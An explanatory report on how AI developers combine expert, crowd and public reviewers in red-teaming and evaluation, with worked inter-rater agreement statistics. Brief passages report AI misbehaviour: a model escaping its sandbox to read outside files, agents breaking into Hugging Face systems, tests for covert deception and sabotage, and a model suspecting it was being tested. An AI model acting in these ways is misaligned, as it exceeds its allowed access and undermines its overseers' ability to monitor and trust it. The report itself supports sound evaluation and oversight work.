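# Combining expert and crowd review in AI evaluation and red-teaming

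## Three groups of reviewers and the two jobs they do

An AI evaluation assesses what an AI model can do, or how safely it behaves, against a stated measure. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Developers use three groups of people for both: experts hired to test a system, contracted workers who label its outputs in volume, and members of the public who report failures they come across. Combining the groups is difficult because they notice different things and cost very different amounts, and because many of the most important questions have no known right answer to check their judgments against.

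The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises and cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). Success in those settings is usually easy to see, since the attacker either got into the network or did not. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how the term widened with generative AI to cover provoking a model into wrong or unwanted responses. Someone then has to decide what counts as unwanted. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that the term still had no settled meaning and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". In guidance from July 2024, the American standards institute NIST defined it as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs.

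*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, compares red-teaming with benchmark testing. A benchmark test puts the same fixed prompts to every model so that anyone can compare the scores. Red-teamers change their prompts as they go, building on whatever seems to be working. A team can therefore show that a model has a vulnerability, but cannot easily claim that the model is safer or riskier than another.

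### Who the reviewers are

An expert reviewer is someone the developer picks for credentials or experience in the subject under test, such as a psychiatrist for conversations about self-harm or a biosecurity specialist for questions about pathogens. Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others, and they know what a competent attacker would ask next. They are also scarce and expensive. Developers have disclosed little about costs, but according to Ofcom, OpenAI apparently paid about $100 an hour to 50 experts, who each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, for a total of between $50,000 and $200,000. Experts tend to miss problems outside their training because they mostly try what their own field suggests to them. They also get tired, and one of Ofcom's interviewees put the "saturation point" of red-teamers at about 20 hours of reviewing.

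Developers use contracted raters, hired through a platform or vendor, to label or compare large numbers of outputs under written instructions. In another exercise that Ofcom cites, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour, and they produced nearly 40,000 attacking prompts over eight months. The expert and crowd rates date from 2022 and 2023, but the gap between them, at least five to one, is probably more stable than either rate. Raters do well when the instructions are enough to decide the answer, and badly when the danger isn't obvious from the text. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can't tell a working synthesis from confident nonsense, and may well rate the nonsense as more dangerous.

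A public reporter is anyone outside the developer who submits a failure, whether through a bounty, a competition, a disclosure channel or a button in the product. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), members of the public can find real-world failures and "off-label" uses that experts may not anticipate, such as a system breaking down in a particular language or culture. Knowledge of AI seems to matter less than one might expect. The social media company Snap offered bounties to expert hackers for getting past the filters on its AI features. A member of its safety team, quoted by Ofcom, expressed surprise that many of them knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence.

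What the public misses is harder to identify, because unsent reports leave no record. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know the channels existed. The reports that do arrive cover only what people happened to notice and bothered to write up, so they cannot be used to estimate how common a failure is.

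Public reports also take time to review. In an example from ordinary software, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how much time open reporting took at curl, the data-transfer tool that Stenberg maintains. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. On those numbers, each genuine vulnerability took between 30 and 240 person-hours to find.

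By 2026, AI assistance had improved the reports sent to curl, but the team was under more pressure than when most of them were rubbish. In his *Daniel's week* note of April 11, Stenberg (2026) called the quality of incoming reports high, although the team confirmed only one of that week's seven. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he said reports were arriving at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate, and were now long, detailed and better than ever before. Curl is only an analogy for AI evaluation, where sorting reports if anything takes more work. A curl maintainer can usually establish whether a bug is real, but a person sorting complaints about a chatbot's tone often cannot tell whether they are valid.

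### Finding and judging

Red-teaming exercises usually mix two jobs that are worth distinguishing: finding failures that nobody knew about, and judging whether each of many outputs fails and how badly.

When the job is to find a failure, only one tester has to succeed. If each tester has a one in a hundred chance of finding a given failure, and 300 testers try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. It hardly matters if nearly all the testers find nothing, or if some submit worthless reports, provided somebody checks the submissions.

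Suppose similar people do the other job, judging, and label 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) break the rules. If they catch 80% of the bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, they will flag 160 real failures and 490 good outputs. The measured failure rate will be 6.5%, more than three times the true one, and about three in four flags will be false. These people have done well at finding failures, but their estimate of the failure rate is wrong. If a stricter or laxer set of raters labels the next version of the model, the measured rate will also change even if the model's behaviour hasn't.

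So the same trait can make a group strong at one job and weak at the other. A crowd finds failures because its members differ in language, habits and ideas of what is offensive. Those differences also make its judgments less consistent, since two people with different ideas of harm give the same output different scores. A specialist may spot a failure that nobody else could and still be a poor rater, because long experience can leave people with firm standards that they don't readily set aside for written instructions. A contracted rater with no standing in the field but forty hours' practice on the instructions could easily be more consistent than the specialist.

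One form of red-teaming in the NIST guidance divides the work roughly along this line. When specialists are hard to recruit, members of the public write the prompts and experts modify or verify them.

### Three kinds of question

How much a reviewer's quality matters, and whether anyone can measure it, depends on the question.

Some questions have a checkable answer. For example, any reviewer or script can find out whether a piece of code runs by running it, and the developer can then grade other reviewers' answers against the result.

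Other questions require a specialist to check. Whether a laboratory protocol would work is a factual question, but testing it might take months in the lab, and nobody should try it with a dangerous pathogen. The developer has to rely on the specialist's opinion, which few people can challenge. Sometimes the law also prevents direct testing. Ofcom points out that firms cannot directly test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime in the UK. The child-safety group Thorn suggests testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict a child, then inferring from the results whether it could produce abuse material.

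Competent people disagree on some questions, such as how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal user. One clinician may want an immediate referral to a crisis line, while another thinks this would read as a brush-off and end the conversation. Adding clinicians does not resolve the disagreement, and neither would following up with the user, since nobody can observe what the other reply would have done. The advocacy group Data and Society, quoted by Ofcom, considers the method most useful where everyone agrees that a flaw is a flaw, which is probably not the case here.

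Running the code gives the developer an answer key, a list of correct verdicts to mark reviewers against. The developer has no answer key for the laboratory protocol because they can't find out whether it works, and none for the reply to the suicidal user because there may be no single correct verdict. If two virologists disagree about whether a protocol works, one of them is wrong, but if two psychiatrists disagree about a reply, perhaps neither is wrong.

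A single output can raise all of these questions. A reviewer can check in a minute whether the helpline number in a reply works, but a pharmacist is needed to check whether its remark about a medicine is accurate, and people may disagree about whether its tone was right. It seems sensible to split the output up this way before deciding who should review it.

### One finding, from report to automated test

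An invented case shows how the groups and the jobs fit together. A woman in Lisbon is talking to a chatbot in Portuguese about her insomnia. After about thirty messages, she writes that it would be easier not to wake up. The chatbot replies with tips for a bedtime routine. She is safe, but the reply bothers her, so she presses the report button.

On the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, the reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters must not submit such material, because even possessing it can be illegal. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most existing forms have a set field only for the model's name. Longer forms would help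 recipients but discourage people from reporting. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

**Reproduction.** An employee feeds the same conversation to the same version of the chatbot. Its replies vary from run to run, so the employee does this 20 times, and the reply misses the remark again in seven of them. This step might have failed even if the flaw was real, if the woman's report had left out the earlier messages or the version.

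**Triage** means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and the team that should handle them. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after lengthy prompting, say over 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not behave like that. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for jailbreaks, but it looks like a mistake when the user is a lonely person at two in the morning, who might talk for that long. In the invented case, the triager passes the report to the mental-health team.

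**Rating.** The team writes 200 variants of the conversation in several languages and has two contracted raters score every reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of each score. A reply scores 0 if it ignores the sign of danger, 1 if it gives a helpline number and changes the subject, and 2 if it responds to the person and asks about her safety. The bedtime tips might have passed on a plain safe/unsafe scale, since they contain nothing harmful. In an example that Ofcom gives, the testing firm ActiveFence uses a graded scale for much the same reason, to separate a proper refusal from a reply that is safe only because the model failed to recognise the prompt.

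Before they start, the raters go through calibration, which teaches them to apply the same standard. They score practice items and discuss their differences. A developer can also calibrate afterwards by correcting statistically for a rater who marks too harshly.

**Adjudication.** The raters still disagree on 30 of the 200 replies, so a psychiatrist reviews those and decides their final scores. Her ruling does not establish which rater was right, and another psychiatrist might have ruled the other way.

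The developer turns the review into a test by storing the prompts, rubric and rulings and reusing them on every new version of the model. Each run applies the psychiatrist's judgement, including any error in it, to replies she will never see. Ofcom lists new test cases among the uses of red-team findings, alongside retraining and new filters.

### The model grader, and what it means for a review to be good

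Each run of such a test produces new replies, and people are too slow to score them all. Developers therefore often add a fourth kind of reviewer, the model grader, which is an AI model that scores the output against the rubric. Schwartz and colleagues link this practice to the limits on what evaluators can analyse at scale.

A model grader does not get tired, but it can make the same mistake on every output of a certain type. Automated classifiers, which are related but simpler, have done this. One developer told Ofcom about classifiers that mistook pictures of belly buttons for sexual content, and Ofcom's own study found that a popular hate-speech detection tool misclassified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. These examples date from 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about current models, but they still suggest that people should score a sample of the same outputs and compare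 the results. The human scores then become the standard for judging the grader, so a developer can't be more confident in the grader than in its human reviewers.

Reliability is how far repeated reviews of the same output give the same result, and validity is how far a review measures what it is meant to measure, such as real harm to a user. A model grader that gave full marks to every reply containing a helpline number would be almost perfectly reliable but invalid, because it would pass a reply that recites the number and then changes the subject. Human raters can all make the same mistake if their instructions or training lead them to it, and their agreement will then look like evidence that they are right.

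A developer can measure validity directly when running the code shows whether reviewers were right. In the cases of the laboratory protocol and the suicidal user, the developer can measure reliability by asking the same reviewer again or asking another, but has to argue for validity from indirect evidence.

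## What developers' own documents say about combining reviewers

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how a developer brings outside experts into testing. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the company's practice since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They divide a campaign, one scoped effort to test a model or a subject, into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing which version of the model they will see, giving them tools and instructions, and turning their findings into evaluations.

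### OpenAI's design for a campaign

Before inviting outside experts, OpenAI's staff do some threat modelling, which means working out who might cause what harm with the system, and how. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Staff choose the first areas because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts can then broaden or refine the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people.

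A company that starts from its staff's own hypotheses can miss problems that nobody there suspects. For example, it may never invite the clinician who would have noticed that a model handles eating disorders badly. OpenAI partly guards against this by giving some testers open-ended instructions.

Choosing which version of a model to test involves a trade-off. Testing a model without safeguards shows its underlying capabilities, which is useful early on, but the findings may be out of date by launch, and a half-trained model can be so awkward to use that testers underrate it. Testing the released product shows exactly what users encounter, but only after it has reached them. The choice also affects whether a developer can compare its reviewers. If virologists tested the model without safeguards and contracted raters tested the finished one, a difference in the failure rates they found would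 mostly reflect the safeguards.

The testing interface steers people towards either looking for problems or judging outputs. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, while a labelling screen directs testers to set tasks and yields more structured data. OpenAI has also used platforms that show several replies to one prompt side by side, and has given some testers programmatic access so they can run prompts in bulk.

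Each red-teamer then writes up their findings, usually in a fixed format. This commonly includes the prompt and the model's response (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The notes are probably the most useful part for anyone checking the work, because a colleague can dispute a reason more easily than a bare rating. One chemist might rate an answer "high" because the procedure would work, and another because the subject is alarming. However, Ahmad and colleagues don't describe having a second red-teamer score the same finding, so the design offers no way to tell whether two testers mean the same thing by a risk level.

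After the campaign, OpenAI decides whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, staff either write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. In practice, testers judge the risk, and their objections to a policy are useful input, but the company decides what the policy is and whether an example violates it.

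Sometimes this sorting makes a hard question easier. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when replying. People could disagree about how dangerous that is, since it bears on fraud and impersonation. But the assistant is supposed to use only its preset voices, so OpenAI could build an evaluation that detects any other voice.

### From a person's prompt to an automated test

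Campaigns of this kind take a lot of money and staff time, which Ahmad and colleagues give as a reason to turn the findings into tests that OpenAI can rerun cheaply. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. A language model writes the request that DALL-E 3 turns into a picture, so it can refuse or reword a bad request before any image exists. Open-ended red-teaming had exposed gaps around misleading images, jailbreaks for sexual content, and self-harm imagery. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the red-teamers' originals. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model had refused each offending request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy.

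Using GPT-4 to write extra prompts gives the developer far more test cases than the red-teamers could write, but GPT-4 also marks the results. If it doesn't recognise a slang term for self-harm, it is unlikely to write prompts that use the term or to flag one that gets through. A check on wording also looks weak against "visual synonyms", prompts that describe something innocent that looks like something forbidden, which red-teamers had already found in DALL-E systems. Ahmad and colleagues do not report checking the classifier's verdicts against human ones for DALL-E 3.

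Other findings lead to tests that don't depend on reviewers' opinions. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. In response, OpenAI tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage and another could recover it.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated attackers as able to produce many attacks, but says they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. The company's researchers tried to fix this by training an attacking model with a reward for differing from its past attempts. By 2026, automated attackers had a large part in red-teaming at OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable broadly released model in September 2026, describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests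 whose prompts all came from attacker models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether the model could also resist unfamiliar attackers.

Members of the public also supply test cases. OpenAI keeps a set of anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and runs each new model on them. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Because an earlier model went wrong in these conversations, the company warns against treating the results as the error rate in ordinary use.

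Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, people need to know more to judge an output's risk correctly. Automation does little about this problem, and the Astra results suggest that it has already reached virology. On a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, 36 virology experts answered 22.1% correctly on average, and Astra scored 55.8%. An average member of that group reviewing Astra's virology advice would therefore know fewer of the answers than the model, although the experts may be better judges than their scores suggest, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

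### The people behind the GPT-6 Astra results

The table covers six exercises in the Astra card in which people set the standard, did the testing or supplied the cases. "Not given" means OpenAI leaves the detail out of its description of that exercise.

| Exercise | People and credentials | Time spent | Basis for judging Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virology experts | Not given | 80th-percentile expert score, 31%; Astra 55.8% |
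| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 19 PhD scientists, each with over a year of laboratory work | Not given | 80th-percentile expert score, 54%; Astra 41.4% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 12 independent PhD experts | Not given | 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%; Astra 48.4% |
| Thresholds for three new biological design tests | 14 external experts | Not given | Survey and internal discussion; Astra below all three thresholds |
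| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research, an outside safety group; headcount not given | Three days | Behaviour in six simulated environments |
| Factual errors | ChatGPT users; number not given | Not given | Whether Astra makes an error, or repeats the flagged one |

OpenAI gives no figure for agreement between reviewers in any of these six descriptions. Agreement matters even for the question sets, which have an answer key, because specialists wrote the key. PhD-level virologists, some still doctoral candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed the virology questions, and the average expert who then sat the test disagreed with them on nearly four questions in five. Experts got credit only for picking every true statement and no false one, and the questions were meant to be hard, which probably explains much of the gap. But a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from experts who were wrong and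 how much from questions on which good virologists differ.

The thresholds are uncertain because the samples are small. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so one or two unusually strong recruits could shift it substantially. If the 12 were a random draw from all suitable scientists, a confidence interval of about 91% for the true 80th percentile would run from the seventh-lowest score, just above the middle of the group, to the highest. Astra beat the 36.4% threshold by 12 points, but the card gives only the percentile, not the spread of the 12 scores, so readers can't judge whether that margin is comfortable.

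How a developer scores refusals can determine whether a model beats an expert baseline. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI took the experts' most common response to each question, which gave a baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as successes, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice when the concern is that they hide a model's ability. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its calculation, so the two organisations' percentages aren't directly comparable.

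The 14-expert survey is closer to pure judgment. OpenAI used it to decide what score on a test of biological design skill should start to worry people. For a test in which the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein, it settled on 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Astra's best result was 0.40. The company says the threshold was difficult to set and is preliminary, but it does not publish the spread of the 14 answers. If they clustered between 0.55 and 0.65, Astra is clearly below the threshold, but if they ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, some of the experts thought Astra had already passed it. The card usefully describes whom OpenAI asked and what it did with the answers, but it does not show whether another 14 experts would have led to the same threshold.

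Human reviewers sometimes corrected a result that had seemed clear. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser while in-house experts watched, forbidden to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. In SecureBio's test of how well a model can help someone evade DNA-order screening, one of Astra's responses was the first the group had seen earn full credit on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts then read it and doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable in practice. The rubric apparently measured something slightly different from what the experts cared about.

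Apollo similarly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it recorded in Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. In one simulated task, for example, testers found false data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But they had three days, and the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting.

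### Who finds the failure and who rates it

Anthropic also relies on outsiders to find problems. In its account of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. That may well be right, but as in OpenAI's campaigns, an outsider found the problem and the developer judged how serious it was.

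The developer also decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When a judgment is that close, it would help to know how many qualified people reviewed the evidence and how many of them would have decided differently.

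### The order in which the groups come in

Read together, these documents suggest that developers tend to bring in the groups in a similar order. Staff and specialists come first, to settle the threat models and write the questions or the rubric. For the unpublished-protocol test in the Astra card, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, then wrote three questions about each by introducing a realistic mistake. Other experts reviewed the questions before the 12 independent PhDs took the test. Having different people write, check and take the test is good practice because people tend to overestimate how clear their own questions are.

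Large-scale grading can start once there is a rubric. Model graders now do much of this work, though it also suits contracted raters. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Mowshowitz names the growing automation of evaluation as a concern and argues that capabilities were outrunning the company's formal tests. People still step in when automated judges disagree. In one Astra test, OpenAI's staff read the transcripts where a monitoring model had missed something. They decided that most of the misses were flaws in the evaluation, including cases where the monitor and the grader disagreed about which actions needed the user's approval.

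Testing also moves closer to the real product as release approaches. OpenAI says that by the fourth phase of outside red-teaming for GPT-4o in 2024, testers were holding live voice conversations through the iPhone app, as ordinary users would.

Bounties pay for each valid finding, and the subject affects who can take part. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a jailbreak can help bad actors if it spreads before the developer has dealt with it, and they call for strict control over access. For pathogens or chemical weapons, that is a good argument for a private bounty with vetted, invited testers. Bounties for prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model, are easier to open to a larger group because a tester can prove an attack with a harmless payload. An Anthropic system card from June 2026 lists a live bug bounty and external red-teaming among its tests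 for prompt injection.

Public channels, such as the error flags in ChatGPT and OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, get most of their material after release because most people have no access before then. So the group with the widest range of languages and habits sees the model last, when a failure can already hurt someone. A developer could involve some of those people earlier by recruiting testers for the languages they speak or the places they live, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest.

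### Outside evaluators inside the companies

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12. An embedded evaluator can examine training, incident records and internal tests as well as a model's outputs, and can therefore assess the developer's own review process.

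Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can still require cuts in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material was cut and whether it thinks the cut was justified.

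METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where reviews are narrow and publication needs Anthropic's permission. The group with the most specialised knowledge of biological risk therefore has the least freedom to report on it. There may be good security reasons for that, but it could also explain why a biology finding from that tier is not published.

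Anthropic says that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose work it funds directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

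OpenAI took longer, publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on September 22, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that also appeared in Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this.

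On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

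Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak only with staff OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (the story also ran as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak with other employees. Mowshowitz thinks well of the four choices and is glad the pilot exists, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.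 That seems right given the published terms, particularly compared with the access METR has at Anthropic.

Access does not guarantee sound judgments either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An earlier investigation supports her point. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to work out what had happened. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output often missed key details or was overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

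ITPro reports that the assessors at OpenAI can see evaluation data, code and model checkpoints, depending on the evaluation. If the evaluation data includes individual reviewers' scores, an assessor could work out how often two reviewers gave the same output the same verdict. But all four assignments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and as described so far, none covers the 14-expert survey or the small expert groups behind the biology thresholds. OpenAI could make those easier to check without on-site assessors by publishing the 14 survey answers with the names removed.

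## How agreement between reviewers is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. This percentage is misleading when most outputs are safe, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Statisticians have proposed several measures that account for this, but they can give very different values for the same ratings.

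### From percentage agreement to kappa

Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 outputs as safe or unsafe. Each flags 50 as unsafe, but they have only 20 flags in common. Each therefore flags 30 outputs that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 920. They agree on 940 outputs, or 94%, but each reviewer flags only 40% of the outputs that the other flags.

Suppose the two reviewers had each flagged 50 of the 1,000 outputs at random. The chance that both flag a given output is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both pass it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They would therefore agree on about 90.5% of the outputs without reading any of them.

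Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, credits reviewers only with agreement above that level:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance by 0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035, out of a possible 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37, which means their agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. If each had flagged half the outputs, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

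A real data set shows how much the flagging rate affects kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, describes 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who said whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5% of the children, slightly less often than the two reviewers' verdicts. But about two thirds of the children said yes, so chance would produce far less agreement than it would between the reviewers, and kappa is 0.80.

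### The dispute over rare failures

Critics of kappa object that its value can be low even when reviewers agree on almost everything. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which tests how coding models respond to requests for malicious code, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with identifying this paradox. The paradox is a practical problem for AI developers because it can arise when labels are lopsided, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that such labels are common in safety evaluation.

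The critics have a point, because kappa depends on the outputs as well as on the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the outputs are bad, the reviewers agree on 79% of all outputs and kappa is 0.58. If 2% are bad, they agree on 90% but kappa drops to 0.18, even though they are just as accurate. A developer that measured kappa before and after fixing most of its model's failures might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

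If neither reviewer flags anything, expected agreement is 1 and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. Software may still print a number, which is probably why *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which its raters agreed every time.

The best-known alternative is the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that reviewers are certain about some outputs and guess on the rest with 50/50 odds. He estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the two reviewers flag. This estimate can never exceed 0.5. For the reviewers who flagged 50 outputs each, it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93, compared with a kappa of 0.37.

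*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 whenever one of the two verdicts accounts for more than about 60% of cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied kappa and AC1 to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. The researchers thought the higher value was more reasonable because the clinicians had agreed so often.

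Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent reviewers with the same flagging rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it rises as failures become rarer even if percentage agreement stays the same. In their example, two raters each give a positive verdict to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke describe pressure on researchers to replace kappa with AC1 but keep kappa's verbal labels as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

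For safety review, Vach and Gerke seem to have the better argument, because the rare flags are what the developer needs. Two reviewers who each flagged 50 of the 1,000 outputs at random would typically get an AC1 of about 0.90, and 0.89 even if they had no flags in common. The reviewers who catch 80% of bad outputs also score 0.89 when 2% are bad, although about three in four of their flags are false. Their kappa of 0.18 is at least a warning. But if the failure rate changes between two versions of a model, kappa cannot be used to tell whether reviewers have got better or worse.

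Another proposal, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets expected agreement at 50% regardless of how often reviewers flag items. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports it alongside kappa because it depends only on observed agreement. PABAK is therefore the raw percentage agreement on a different scale, so 94% agreement always gives 0.88.

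A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each verdict, as the documentation for GATE, a text-processing toolkit, suggests. In the original example, agreement is 40% on "unsafe" and 97% on "safe", which is more informative than any single coefficient. Better still, the developer can publish the four counts (20, 30, 30 and 920) so that readers can calculate every measure in this dispute.

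### More reviewers and graded scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more by averaging agreement over every pair. Suppose three reviewers label 100 outputs. They all pass 80, all flag 8, and split on 12, with one flag each time. In each split, only one of the three pairs agrees, so average pairwise agreement is (88 + 12 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.92. Flags make up 36 of the 300 labels, or 12%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.79. Fleiss's kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.62.

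Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's own flagging rate. The reviewers can therefore change from one output to the next, as long as each output gets the same number of reviewers. Pooling doesn't solve the prevalence problem, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes as common to all kappa-like measures. Reported margins of error may also be unreliable, because Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that a formula built into widely used software gives invalid confidence intervals.

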